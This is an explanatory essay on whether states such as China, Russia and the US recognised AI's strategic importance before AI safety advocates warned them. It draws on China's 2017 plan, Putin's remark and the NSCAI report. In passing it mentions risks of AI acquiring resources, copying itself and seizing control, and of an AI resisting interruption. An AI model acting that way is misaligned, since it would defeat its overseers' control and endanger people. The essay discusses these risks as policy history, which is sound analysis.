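# Had governments recognised AI's strategic importance before AI safety advocates raised it?

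## The dispute over whether advocates alerted governments

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds even the best humans at nearly all such tasks. Several large companies openly say they are trying to build one or the other. AI safety advocates, a loose movement of researchers, charities and campaigners, have argued for more than a decade that success could end in catastrophe, for instance because people lose control of the systems. Many of them now make this argument to governments.

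Some advocates think warning governments about AI is a mistake, or at least a gamble. An official who accepts that AI could end civilisation has also accepted that it could be enormously powerful, and may conclude that their own state should build it before a rival does. A warning might therefore start a race toward AGI if states were not yet in one, but if they were already racing, another warning would add little danger and might do some good. The right strategy thus depends partly on what governments had understood about AI, when they understood it, and who had told them.

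*AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) is a leading statement of the worry that advocates could alert governments. It advised against publicising AGI risk to the general public if AGI was likely to arrive before 2030, because governments might enter the race sooner. But the post, which sets out Siméon Campos's ideas, limits this advice to a world where governments know little about AGI. If governments were already discussing AGI, Campos thought that talking about accidents was probably a good strategy.

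### The "already awake" argument

People who think governments needed no telling usually reason along these lines:

1. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI, and Vladimir Putin said that the nation that leads in AI will rule the world. In 2021 a US national commission warned that America was unprepared for the competition. In October 2022 the US cut back China's access to advanced chips.
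2. States that say and do such things have recognised AI's importance and are competing over it.
3. A warning can start or speed up a race only if it tells a state something it had not recognised.
4. Therefore, warning governments about advanced AI adds little to the danger of a race.

The word "AI" can mean different things in the second and fourth lines of the argument. A state may want to lead in face recognition, factory robots and drones without considering machines that outperform people at everything. The conclusion follows only with the further premise that the AI these states had recognised as important was the AI that advocates warn about.

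Readers of Campos's post disputed this premise in December 2022. Karl von Wendt, a novelist about to publish a book on AGI risk, cited Putin and doubted that public discussion would bring in anyone who was not already trying to build AGI. Campos answered that people in industry and policy who talk about "AI" mostly mean older or narrower techniques, and put the chance that Putin was not thinking of AGI at about 60%. Haydn Belfield, another commenter, put it above 90%. Von Wendt then set the quotation aside as beside the point and argued more broadly that the idea of AGI was already in novels, newspapers and popular science books, so it was far too late to suppress it.

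That may well be true, but governments don't necessarily fund an idea because it is widely known. Campos pointed to spending. By simeon_c's estimate, the largest training runs of the day cost no more than about $200 million, while France alone could have put $50 billion into AGI. As a test, Campos proposed checking whether any national government would, by 2030, spend more than $1 billion in a single year on a joint project with a laboratory to speed up AGI research. Belfield thought some serious partnership was more likely than not if large leaps in capability came near, and expected states to direct AI much as they direct cyber weapons, by funding and regulating private firms. Neither described a government that was already doing this for AGI.

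The argument also assumes that governments acted independently of the AI safety movement, and that a government either recognises AI's importance or doesn't. If people from the movement helped bring about the commission's findings or the chip controls, those events are poor evidence that governments recognised AI's importance unaided, and may even support the worry that advocates alerted them. Recognition can also be partial, so a warning can still push a government that already knows a little and does a little to go further.

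### Three kinds of awareness

A state with strategic-technology awareness treats AI as important to its economy and armed forces, as it might treat semiconductors. A state with AGI awareness treats AGI or superintelligence as a real prospect that could decide the balance of power. A state with loss-of-control awareness treats advanced AI as something that could escape human control, whoever builds it.

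Strategic-technology awareness, AGI awareness and loss-of-control awareness do not always occur together in practice. Advocates fear that officials will have AGI awareness without loss-of-control awareness, believing in the technology's power but not grasping its danger. The three would probably also leave different evidence. Research grants and procurement targets are enough to show strategic-technology awareness. A state that believed in AGI would probably be making a large, expensive effort to build the most advanced systems or to deny rivals the means to build them. A state worried about loss of control would probably be restraining its own laboratories as well as its rival's.

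Officials' own statements are limited evidence of what governments recognised. In the interview *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein that the administration had been building "a foundation for something that was coming", which would arrive after it left office. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, one commenter replied that the government clearly did not know, since a government that did would be nationalising or banning the companies' work. Another thought "the government" was too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated, though individuals and teams inside it surely did. The first commenter's test is very strict, because governments often understand a danger and respond feebly. But the commenter is right that a belief is weak evidence of recognition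 if holding it requires no sacrifice.

So the same questions apply to each case: what officials said, what they did and at what cost, which AI they had in mind, what prompted them, who was involved, and whether any of those people had ties to AI safety.

### What advocates have told each other

The worry predates all the events in the dispute. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. This was one conversation and nobody there was setting policy, but a military audience had considered the danger and seen a reason not to stop.

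Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay that quotes the West Point story, discusses whether advocates should publicise AI arms races. A friend had told the author that they should not, because governments might start earlier and leave less time for safety research. The author took this seriously but guessed that the risk was small. The author argued that popular films had already made super-powerful AI familiar, that nobody can negotiate limits on a technology that governments do not understand, and that governments that think about AI decades ahead have time to bargain and less cause to panic. The last reason is weaker today because few people now assume that governments have decades.

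*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on safety in order to win. Extra teams and extra enmity between them can both raise the chance of disaster, especially where taking risks counts for more than skill. A state that joins the race adds a team and quite possibly some enmity, which is why one more government could matter so much. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' capabilities increases the danger. That result does not show what happens when a government comes to believe in powerful AI, because every team in the model believes in it from the start.

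One LessWrong contributor tentatively suggested that ridicule had helped delay an arms race. AGI seemed nerdy and unrealistic while the public associated it with the *Terminator* films, but the contributor thought a race would come sooner once people believed that whoever built AGI first could take over the world. The contributor conceded that wider attention would also bring talent and money to safety research. Critics replied that advocates were mostly spreading awareness of the risk, not the capability. They also asked why awareness among leaders should lead to a race when it might equally lead to cooperation. Neither side had a precedent to cite other than nuclear weapons.

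By the end of 2021 the public evidence was plentiful, but governments still seemed unmoved. In *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?*, Gooen (2021) wrote that a company announcing a private nuclear arsenal would draw attention, "But with AGI, crickets." Readers suggested that officials took the companies' claims for marketing, that governments were incompetent, or that AGI would arrive too gradually to give any one firm a decisive lead. Gooen disclaimed any expertise in government, so this is an outsider's impression. Still, it is telling that an observer who was looking for AGI awareness, and had every reason to notice it, saw none four years after China's plan and in the same year as the US commission's report.

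In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, described how a warning about AI can go wrong. An advocate wants to explain to a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it in haste could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger unless they believe AI could be that powerful, so the advocate starts there. But the power is also easier to understand, and the friend accepts only that half and tries to make sure that the right people or countries build AI first. Karnofsky called this the "competition" frame and contrasted it with the "caution" frame, in which a furious race could leave everyone worse off.

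Karnofsky reported having seen this happen in several significant instances but declined to give examples, so nobody can check them. Karnofsky was most concerned about national security circles, which seemed to him preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. He proposed changing the message to explain in detail how an AI could turn on the people who built it, because that kind of danger gives nobody a reason to hurry.

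Advocates have found it hard to warn legislators about AI's dangers without also conveying its power. Russell (2023), a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the US Senate that "competence is the problem", as it is for someone losing to a better chess program. His warning depended on AI being highly capable. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, went further with Canadian members of parliament. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he briefly set aside the risk of losing control and explained that the technology would still make all cognitive labour "economically redundant". A listener who remembered only that passage would have learned how valuable AI could be.

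OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed some people's views on alerting governments. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, which supporters and funders of AI safety use, had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI because they might invest in it. After the release set off a race between companies, the same writer thought that talking to governments was among the best options left. Others remained uneasy. A later critic of campaigns for a pause in AI development expected some politicians to conclude that AI was powerful and that they should build it first, and gave such campaigns about even odds of doing more good than harm. A reply argued that it was far too late for this concern, because the companies already had enough money and talent to end the world by themselves, and governments that joined in might even slow development by dividing up the talent and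 chips. The critic answered that attention to AI could still grow, so drawing more of it could still do harm. By this stage the case for talking to governments no longer depended on what any state had known in 2017 or 2022.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. Some advocates blamed themselves. "And we contributed to this," wrote one participant in the forum discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024). Some suspected the influence of "Situational Awareness", a long essay published that June by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI. According to Lawfare's summary, the essay predicted AGI as soon as 2027 and a decisive economic and military advantage for whichever of the US and China reached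 superintelligence first. A critic in the discussion called the commission's proposal a predictable result of years spent telling people that AGI was imminent and immensely powerful. Another participant objected that many advocates had kept quiet to avoid this result, and that the power of AI becomes obvious anyway once it starts to arrive. Nobody in the discussion showed how the commission had reached its recommendation, so the exchange is good evidence that some advocates feared they had influenced it, but weaker evidence that they had.

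Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) puts much of the responsibility on industry, which used the threat of China to win contracts and fend off regulation. According to New Yorker reporting that Transformer relays, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was a sales pitch. The episode bears on the "already awake" argument because American officials were hearing about AGI, in competitive terms, in the same year that states had supposedly recognised AI's importance on their own. The article does not exempt the safety movement, since it lists organisations funded by Open Philanthropy among those that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It discloses that Open Philanthropy, since renamed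 Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder.

Part of the dispute has since moved from whether to alert governments to whether to correct them. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi (2025) argued that if Washington insisted on winning an AI race, it should at least stop giving away its lead in chips. Richard Ngo asked in a comment why an advocate of safety would help an opponent who was "shooting themselves in the foot". A defender answered that Zvi was arguing from his readers' premises and did not want anyone to build superintelligence soon. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought China had neither the will nor the motive to race to AGI unless American companies created a race. If Ruthenis is right, the "already awake" argument fails for China, the country its supporters cite most.

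Those who now lobby legislators say there is hardly any awareness of the danger that concerns them. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* described decision makers as "largely unaware" of the extinction risk from superintelligence, though the campaign group has an interest in saying so. By its own count, it had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little over a year. Its coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers describes superintelligence as a national security threat. Karnofsky worried about such language, but here it serves a campaign to stop anyone from building superintelligence. There are some signs of the response that campaigners want. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's dangers.

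### When did advocacy begin?

To say that governments recognised AI's importance before advocates raised it, one needs a date for the advocates. There are several to choose from:

- April 2011: Shulman (2011), of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), discusses AI arms races and whether treaties could restrain them.
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, publishes *Superintelligence*, which becomes a bestseller.
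- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute, a charity, publishes an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial.
- May 2023: leading researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lobbying papers such as *AI Safety Briefing* still reprint it for Congress.
- December 2023: the US Senate holds a forum on "Doomsday Scenarios", the subject of a written briefing by Omaar (2023). In a statement to the Senate, Bourgon calls human extinction the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to align it with human aims.

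All the events in the "already awake" argument came after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but before 2023, when prominent public appeals to legislators began, so whether they preceded advocacy depends on which is counted as its start. Neither date accounts for quieter channels, such as the $55 million Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on AI. The earliest of the events, China's plan and Putin's remark, came three years after *Superintelligence*, so whether they owed anything to the advocates depends on how each came about.

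## China's 2017 AI plan and Putin's remark

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a plan for what it called a new generation of AI. The council wrote that "AI has become a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). It said China had to seize a major strategic opportunity and build a "first-mover advantage".

The council thought other countries had started this contest. Developed countries had made AI a matter of national competitiveness and security, it wrote, and were trying to take the lead. China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and was strong in speech and image recognition. But it had few original results in basic theory and algorithms, and it trailed in high-end chips. The council set three deadlines for catching up and then leading:

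| Deadline | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

Under the plan, China's core AI industry was to grow to about $22 billion by 2020 and about $150 billion by 2030, at 2017 exchange rates.

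The plan also called for military-civilian integration. The council wanted research institutes, universities, companies and arms makers to be in regular contact so that civilian advances would move quickly into command and decision-making, war-gaming and defence equipment. Military advances would also move into civilian use.

An existing leadership group for science and technology reform was to coordinate the work. The Ministry of Science and Technology was to run the main research projects and house an office for carrying out the plan, and a new committee was to advise on strategy. The council gave no overall budget and expected the money to come from existing state funds, tax breaks and private investors. It wanted the market to play the dominant role and companies to choose their own technical approaches. This is ambitious industrial policy, but one wouldn't expect a state to organise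 a crash programme this way for a weapon that decides the balance of power.

### Which AI the council meant

Two days after the release, Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, said in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) that the features of the "new generation" included deep learning, the integration of several disciplines and collaboration between humans and machines. The council's examples include driverless cars, factory robots, farm sensors, court records and companions for the elderly. The council also hoped AI would track the public's mood in time to preserve "social stability".

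The industry ministry turned these hopes into product targets that December. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of its action plan, by 2020:

- face recognition in complex, moving scenes should identify people correctly more than 90% of the time
- Chinese speech recognition should average 96% accuracy
- translation between Chinese and English should exceed 85% accuracy
- smart televisions should make up more than 90% of the television market.

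Each target is for a product that does one job. The science ministry had taken a similar approach in November, when it picked Baidu to lead on driverless cars, Alibaba on city management, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech.

Some passages in the State Council's plan come closer to describing AGI. The council wanted major breakthroughs by 2030 in brain-inspired intelligence, meaning computers that borrow from the way brains store, recall and reason about information. It also wanted machine learning with "strong generalization capabilities". It even set the goal of hybrid systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But these systems combine people with machines, and the accompanying list of research topics explicitly puts "the human" "in the loop". Such a system wouldn't be AGI, though a person with a very good machine may well outperform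 a person without one.

Determining whether the State Council's 2017 plan mentions AGI requires checking the Chinese original, *新一代人工智能发展规划*. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, occurs there once, at the end of an item on big data, in a phrase that DigiChina translated as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The phrase could also mean mathematical models and theories of AGI. But elsewhere in the plan 通用 means "general-purpose" or "common", as in general-purpose chips and common standards for military and civilian AI, so the phrase probably refers to general-purpose models for AI. Even if it does refer to AGI, the subject takes up only part of one line among dozens of research topics.

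The term for strong AI, 强人工智能, does not appear in the plan. Its characters occur in sequence only where a verb such as "strengthen" comes before "AI". The term for superintelligence, 超级智能, appears only in a phrase about large computing facilities, although the Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had used that term as its title since 2015.

There is just as little evidence that the council was aware of the risk of losing control of AI. It promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, but in Chinese technology policy of the time "controllable" often referred to equipment that foreign suppliers could not spy through or cut off. It also listed "robot alienation and safety supervision" among the problems that countries should study together. The Chinese word for alienation, 异化, is the usual translation of Marx's term for human creations that come to dominate their makers, so the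 council may have had something like runaway machines in mind, but it didn't elaborate. It ranked employment as its main near-term worry about AI and "social ethics" as its main long-term worry.

So the plan is excellent evidence of strategic-technology awareness, and poor evidence that Beijing was racing toward AGI in 2017.

### What prompted the plan

The Chinese government had been interested in AI for at least two years by then. In 2015 the State Council launched "Internet Plus", a policy for spreading internet technology through the economy. To help carry it out, the government issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, translated by CSET as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The plan covers smart homes, cars, drones, security cameras, wearable devices and robots, and aims for a market "measured at the 100-billion level" by 2018. The government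 also wanted computing clusters for very large-scale deep learning, which looks farsighted now, but it had commercial applications in mind.

The 2016 plan has no section on the armed forces and little on rivalry between states beyond exports and technical standards. Fourteen months later, both topics were prominent. Two events are the usual candidates for the cause of this change.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games of a match in China against Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Paul Mozur of the *New York Times* reported in July 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government thought Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who formerly ran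 Google's business in China, later called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", and the US national commission later said that AlphaGo had shocked other nations into action.

The plan's timing fits Lee Sedol's match better than Ke Jie's. The State Council completed its plan only six weeks after Ke Jie lost, too soon for his match to have prompted such a broad document, though the match may have helped win support for it. Neither Chinese plan mentions AlphaGo, so the evidence for its influence is the dates and what insiders told others.

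The other candidate is American policy. In October 2016 the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI together with a national research strategy. The State Council didn't name the United States, but it wrote that developed countries were "intensifying the introduction of plans and strategies" for AI, and the American documents were the most prominent recent examples. Any Chinese official who studied the White House report would have read about AGI and the possibility of an intelligence explosion. But the report accepted the prevailing expert view that AGI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

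There is little evidence that the safety movement influenced the plan. The council cited no safety writing and used almost none of its vocabulary. The drafting took place in private, so outsiders cannot rule out that someone involved had read Bostrom, but the phrase "robot alienation" is weak evidence that they had. The clearest connection is that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind, which developed AlphaGo. If AlphaGo did alarm Beijing, officials were responding to a demonstration of what AI could do and did not need a warning that it might be dangerous.

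### What China spent and achieved

Foreign commentators soon said Beijing was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET, provisionally estimated that civilian and military spending together came to roughly $2 billion to $8 billion in 2018. Google's parent company spent about $21 billion on research of all kinds that year. A few billion dollars is substantial support for a favoured industry, but it would be surprisingly little for a government that expected AGI to decide its fate.

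Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology, also doubted China's strength. His *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) scored countries on the ingredients of AI capability, such as chips, data, research talent and commercial activity. China scored 17 to America's 33 and trailed in everything except access to data. Ding wrote this at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, so at least one person inside the AI safety world was telling Western readers that the Chinese threat was smaller than they thought.

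The plan has gone well by the council's own targets. In 2023 Chinese officials put the core AI industry at 500 billion RMB, already past the target for 2025, though they had some freedom in deciding which companies to count. It is hard to say how much of this growth the plan caused. Chinese internet companies had strong commercial reasons to invest anyway, and after 2022 American chip controls gave the state another reason to support domestic suppliers.

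### Putin's lesson to schoolchildren

Vladimir Putin made his remark six weeks after the Chinese plan, on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year. He was in the Yaroslavl region, holding an "open lesson" on careers that organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), the Kremlin's English transcript, includes only his opening remarks. In them, Putin urged pupils to choose a profession early and warned that Russia faced larger and technically more advanced competitors. He mentioned space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science there, but not AI.

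Putin made his famous remark later in the event, and it reached foreign readers through news reports. According to AP's *Putin* (2017), he told the students that AI brought "colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict now", and that whoever led in it "will be the ruler of the world". He added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to hold a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how with other nations. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reported that he compared this to the way Russia shares nuclear technology. The promise committed Russia to little, since Russia did not lead in AI, but people who quote the remark as a declaration of intent usually leave the promise out.

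Taken alone, Putin's remark comes closer to AGI awareness than anything in China's plan, because a technology that makes its owner ruler of the world sounds much like superintelligence. But the longer agency report in AAP's *Putin* (2017) suggests a more ordinary explanation. Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had lost would have "no other choice but to surrender". A leader in AI could dominate others this way without AGI. This supports Belfield, who was confident that Putin did not mean AGI, over Campos, who was much less sure.

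Russia was already pursuing this kind of AI. In April 2017 its defence ministry announced a plan to supply the army with AI-powered robotic units by 2025, according to *Putin to Russian students* by EWDN, a news service on the Russian technology industry. EWDN also cited the American defence researcher Gregory Allen, who noted that people still operated Russia's military robots by remote control.

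Russia adopted a national AI strategy in October 2019 that, on paper, went further than China's. Putin's decree discusses "universal (strong)" AI that could think, adapt and solve varied tasks as a person does. It calls building such a system a complex scientific problem and says that solving it could have harmful as well as good consequences. The federal AI project for 2021 to 2024 had a budget of only about 30 billion roubles, or some $400 million over four years, well short of Campos's test of $1 billion in a single year. Officials can therefore write about AGI in a national strategy without acting as though they expect it.

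Coverage abroad soon left out the context of the remark. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017), published in *Fortune*, presented it as a declaration about global power. On the same day, three days after the lesson, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Musk was a prominent backer of AI safety and had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. There is no sign that the AI safety movement prompted Putin's remark, but Musk helped to spread the idea that states were in a race.

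### Beijing's language since 2017

For several years after the plan, Chinese officials still heard about AI mainly as an industry. A lecture for senior officials, translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, first defines the field's aim as giving machines humanlike abilities to perceive, learn, think and act, then covers the widespread use of AI in the economy and the national strategies of six other countries. In 2019 Tan Tieniu, a senior Chinese computer scientist, wrote in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* that general AI was still at its starting stage.

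The vocabulary changed after ChatGPT. In April 2023 the Politburo, which sits near the top of the Communist Party, called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and preventing risks. The country's leaders were now using the term from the obscure line in the 2017 plan, but it was still ambiguous, and they may have meant general-purpose systems like ChatGPT. A Chinese standards committee's AI safety framework from September 2024 is much more explicit. It lists the risk that future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

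That shows awareness of loss-of-control risks, at least on paper, but it can't show that Beijing came to that awareness unaided. Western and Chinese scientists worried about such risks had been meeting since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and newspapers around the world had carried warnings from leading researchers.

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that "super intelligence" was President Trump's new term for AI in general. He had adopted it after posting that he disliked the word AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The name is therefore not evidence that both governments had accepted the prospect of superintelligence.

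The White House added that China had agreed to use the term too. Beijing's account, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not use it. It lists the talks as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", seventh of eight results. Both governments described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

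Xi Jinping's remarks are better evidence than the name of the dialogue. In Washington he said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that each took a similar position in Shenzhen that November, when Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control. Xi's phrase could equally reflect a fear of machines that escape everyone's control or the older Chinese concern that the authorities should be able to supervise a powerful technology.

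Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result from Shenzhen, an agreement between the two presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement applies to the command systems and weapons that the State Council was already planning for in 2017, but it would not stop a laboratory in either country from building superintelligence.

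## The US National Security Commission on AI

The Pentagon was planning for AI on the battlefield well before China published its plan. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced a search for technologies that would preserve America's military lead over China and Russia, which were catching up in precision weapons. The Pentagon came to call this the Third Offset strategy, after two earlier efforts that had relied on nuclear weapons and then on stealth and guided munitions. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put AI at its centre. He wanted machines that could sift data for commanders, advise pilots and fight alongside soldiers. The Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion on the strategy over five years.

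In April 2017, three months before the Chinese plan, Work set up Project Maven. Analysts could not keep up with the drone video from the war against Islamic State, so Work wanted software that could pick out people and vehicles. Google supplied some of the technology, but its employees protested, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract.

These programmes are good evidence that officials saw AI as a strategic technology, and there is no sign that AI safety advocates inspired them. Hagel spoke only a few months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, and he was reacting to rivals' missiles. But finding a truck in a video does not require AGI, so the programmes do not show that officials had AGI in mind.

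### What the White House heard about AGI in 2016

AI safety advocates had reached the civilian side of the government by then. In 2016 the White House science office held four workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked the public for comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces some of the replies. Bostrom's institute proposed research on how to interrupt an AI that has reasons to resist interruption. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to look for failures the way security specialists do. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". But Stephen Smith, replying for the main American association of AI researchers, wrote that most of them were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged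 in novels and "high-school debate clubs".

Officials mostly sided with the sceptics. In their report that October, they wrote that AI systems should be "governable" and consistent with human values, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They also described the worst case, in which people would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". But they expected AGI to take decades, and reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the meantime whether or not the fears were justified. They said it should fix the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund some research on longer-term ones. That reasoning depends on AGI being far away, because a government that expected a rival to build AGI within ten years would hardly treat the two cases alike.

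The White House had also asked researchers how officials could tell that AGI was getting close. Some suggested watching for a single system that could handle many loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all the cleaning in a house. Others suggested watching for one method replacing several, or for systems that could apply what they had learned in one area to another. Large language models made substantial progress toward the last two within about six years.

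President Obama took much the same view in an interview with *Wired*. He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer-term dangers, though he saw "some prudence" in watching for signs of general intelligence. He also mentioned talking to people like Elon Musk who worried about superintelligent machines. Obama had therefore heard the warning before China's plan, Putin's remark or the commission, and he did not start a race to AGI. This counts against the simplest version of the fear that a warning will make governments race. It is weaker evidence of how a president would react once AGI looked near.

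### Who sat on the commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, which President Trump signed in August 2018. NSCAI's *Preface* describes the commission's task as recommending ways to advance AI for national security. The act defined AI broadly enough to include systems "designed to think or act like a human", so the commissioners could study AGI but did not have to.

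Leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, the founder of Project Maven, was vice chair. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* lists the other 13, who included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI researchers from Microsoft and Google. Several of them worked for companies that hoped to sell AI or computing to the government. With Work as vice chair, the commission also partly continued what the Pentagon had been doing since 2014, so it shouldn't count as an entirely separate sign of American interest.

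At least two commissioners had links to AI safety. Jason Matheny was the founding director of CSET, a think tank launched with funding from Open Philanthropy. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had convened AI researchers in 2009 to discuss the field's long-term future and signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in 2015.

The footnotes of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, which the commission circulated in January 2021, also show CSET's influence. The commissioners relied on CSET for figures on foreign students and private investment in AI, and cited a CSET paper on automated cyberattacks whose lead author, Ben Buchanan, later became Biden's AI adviser. AI safety funding therefore helped supply the commission with facts about talent, investment and hacking, but the commissioners cited no CSET work in their passage on AGI.

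### What the commission asked for and got

The 756-page *Final Report* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) came out in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", which they called an "uncomfortable message". They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the infrastructure and skills to use AI throughout their work.

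In their letter, Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, which they called "a modest down payment", and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking. They expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years, and noted that Eisenhower's interstate highways had cost the equivalent of $96 billion. VentureBeat reported that research funding would double repeatedly to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. The commission also wanted regular high-level talks with China about emerging technologies, which people who cite the commission as evidence of a race rarely mention.

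Washington took up some of this:

| Proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| About $35 billion for chipmaking | Congress provided about $52.7 billion for semiconductors in August 2022 |
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | Agencies spent about $1.7 billion in fiscal 2022; a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for $32 billion in May 2024 |
| A shared computing resource for researchers | The National Science Foundation opened a small pilot in January 2024 |
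| A White House council on technology competition | President Biden did not create it |
| A national academy to train digital staff for the government | Congress did not found it |
| A public statement that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons | The US promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop"; Biden and Xi affirmed human control in November 2024 |

It is hard to say how much credit the commission deserves, even for the successes. The chip money was by far the largest item, but a global chip shortage and America's dependence on factories in Taiwan would have worried Congress anyway. Congress had also passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, on 1 January 2021 (CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*), two months before the final report, although the commission had been sending Congress interim recommendations since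 2019. The goal of being AI-ready by 2025 was vague enough that the Pentagon could claim to have met or missed it.

### Does an alarm show that a state was awake?

Supporters of the "already awake" argument can argue that Congress must have noticed AI before it set up a two-year inquiry into it. The commissioners wrote in the draft that the AI revolution was "not a strategic surprise". On this reading, the commission is how a democracy recognises an issue's importance, because officials and executives have to argue in public before anyone spends much money.

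Yet throughout the same document, the commissioners complained that America had not recognised AI's importance. They wrote that AlphaGo's victory had spurred other countries to act but had not had the same effect on America. They thought that the government lagged behind business in most uses of AI, including basic office automation, and that Americans had not considered the public spending they would need. By the commission's account, America was still making little effort in 2021, four years after the great powers were supposedly already racing.

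Such complaints should be discounted somewhat, because a commission has an incentive to find problems that justify its existence, and some of these commissioners' employers stood to gain from the spending the commission recommended. The commissioners' main evidence was China's 2017 plan, so an argument that cites the plan and the commission separately is partly counting the same evidence twice.

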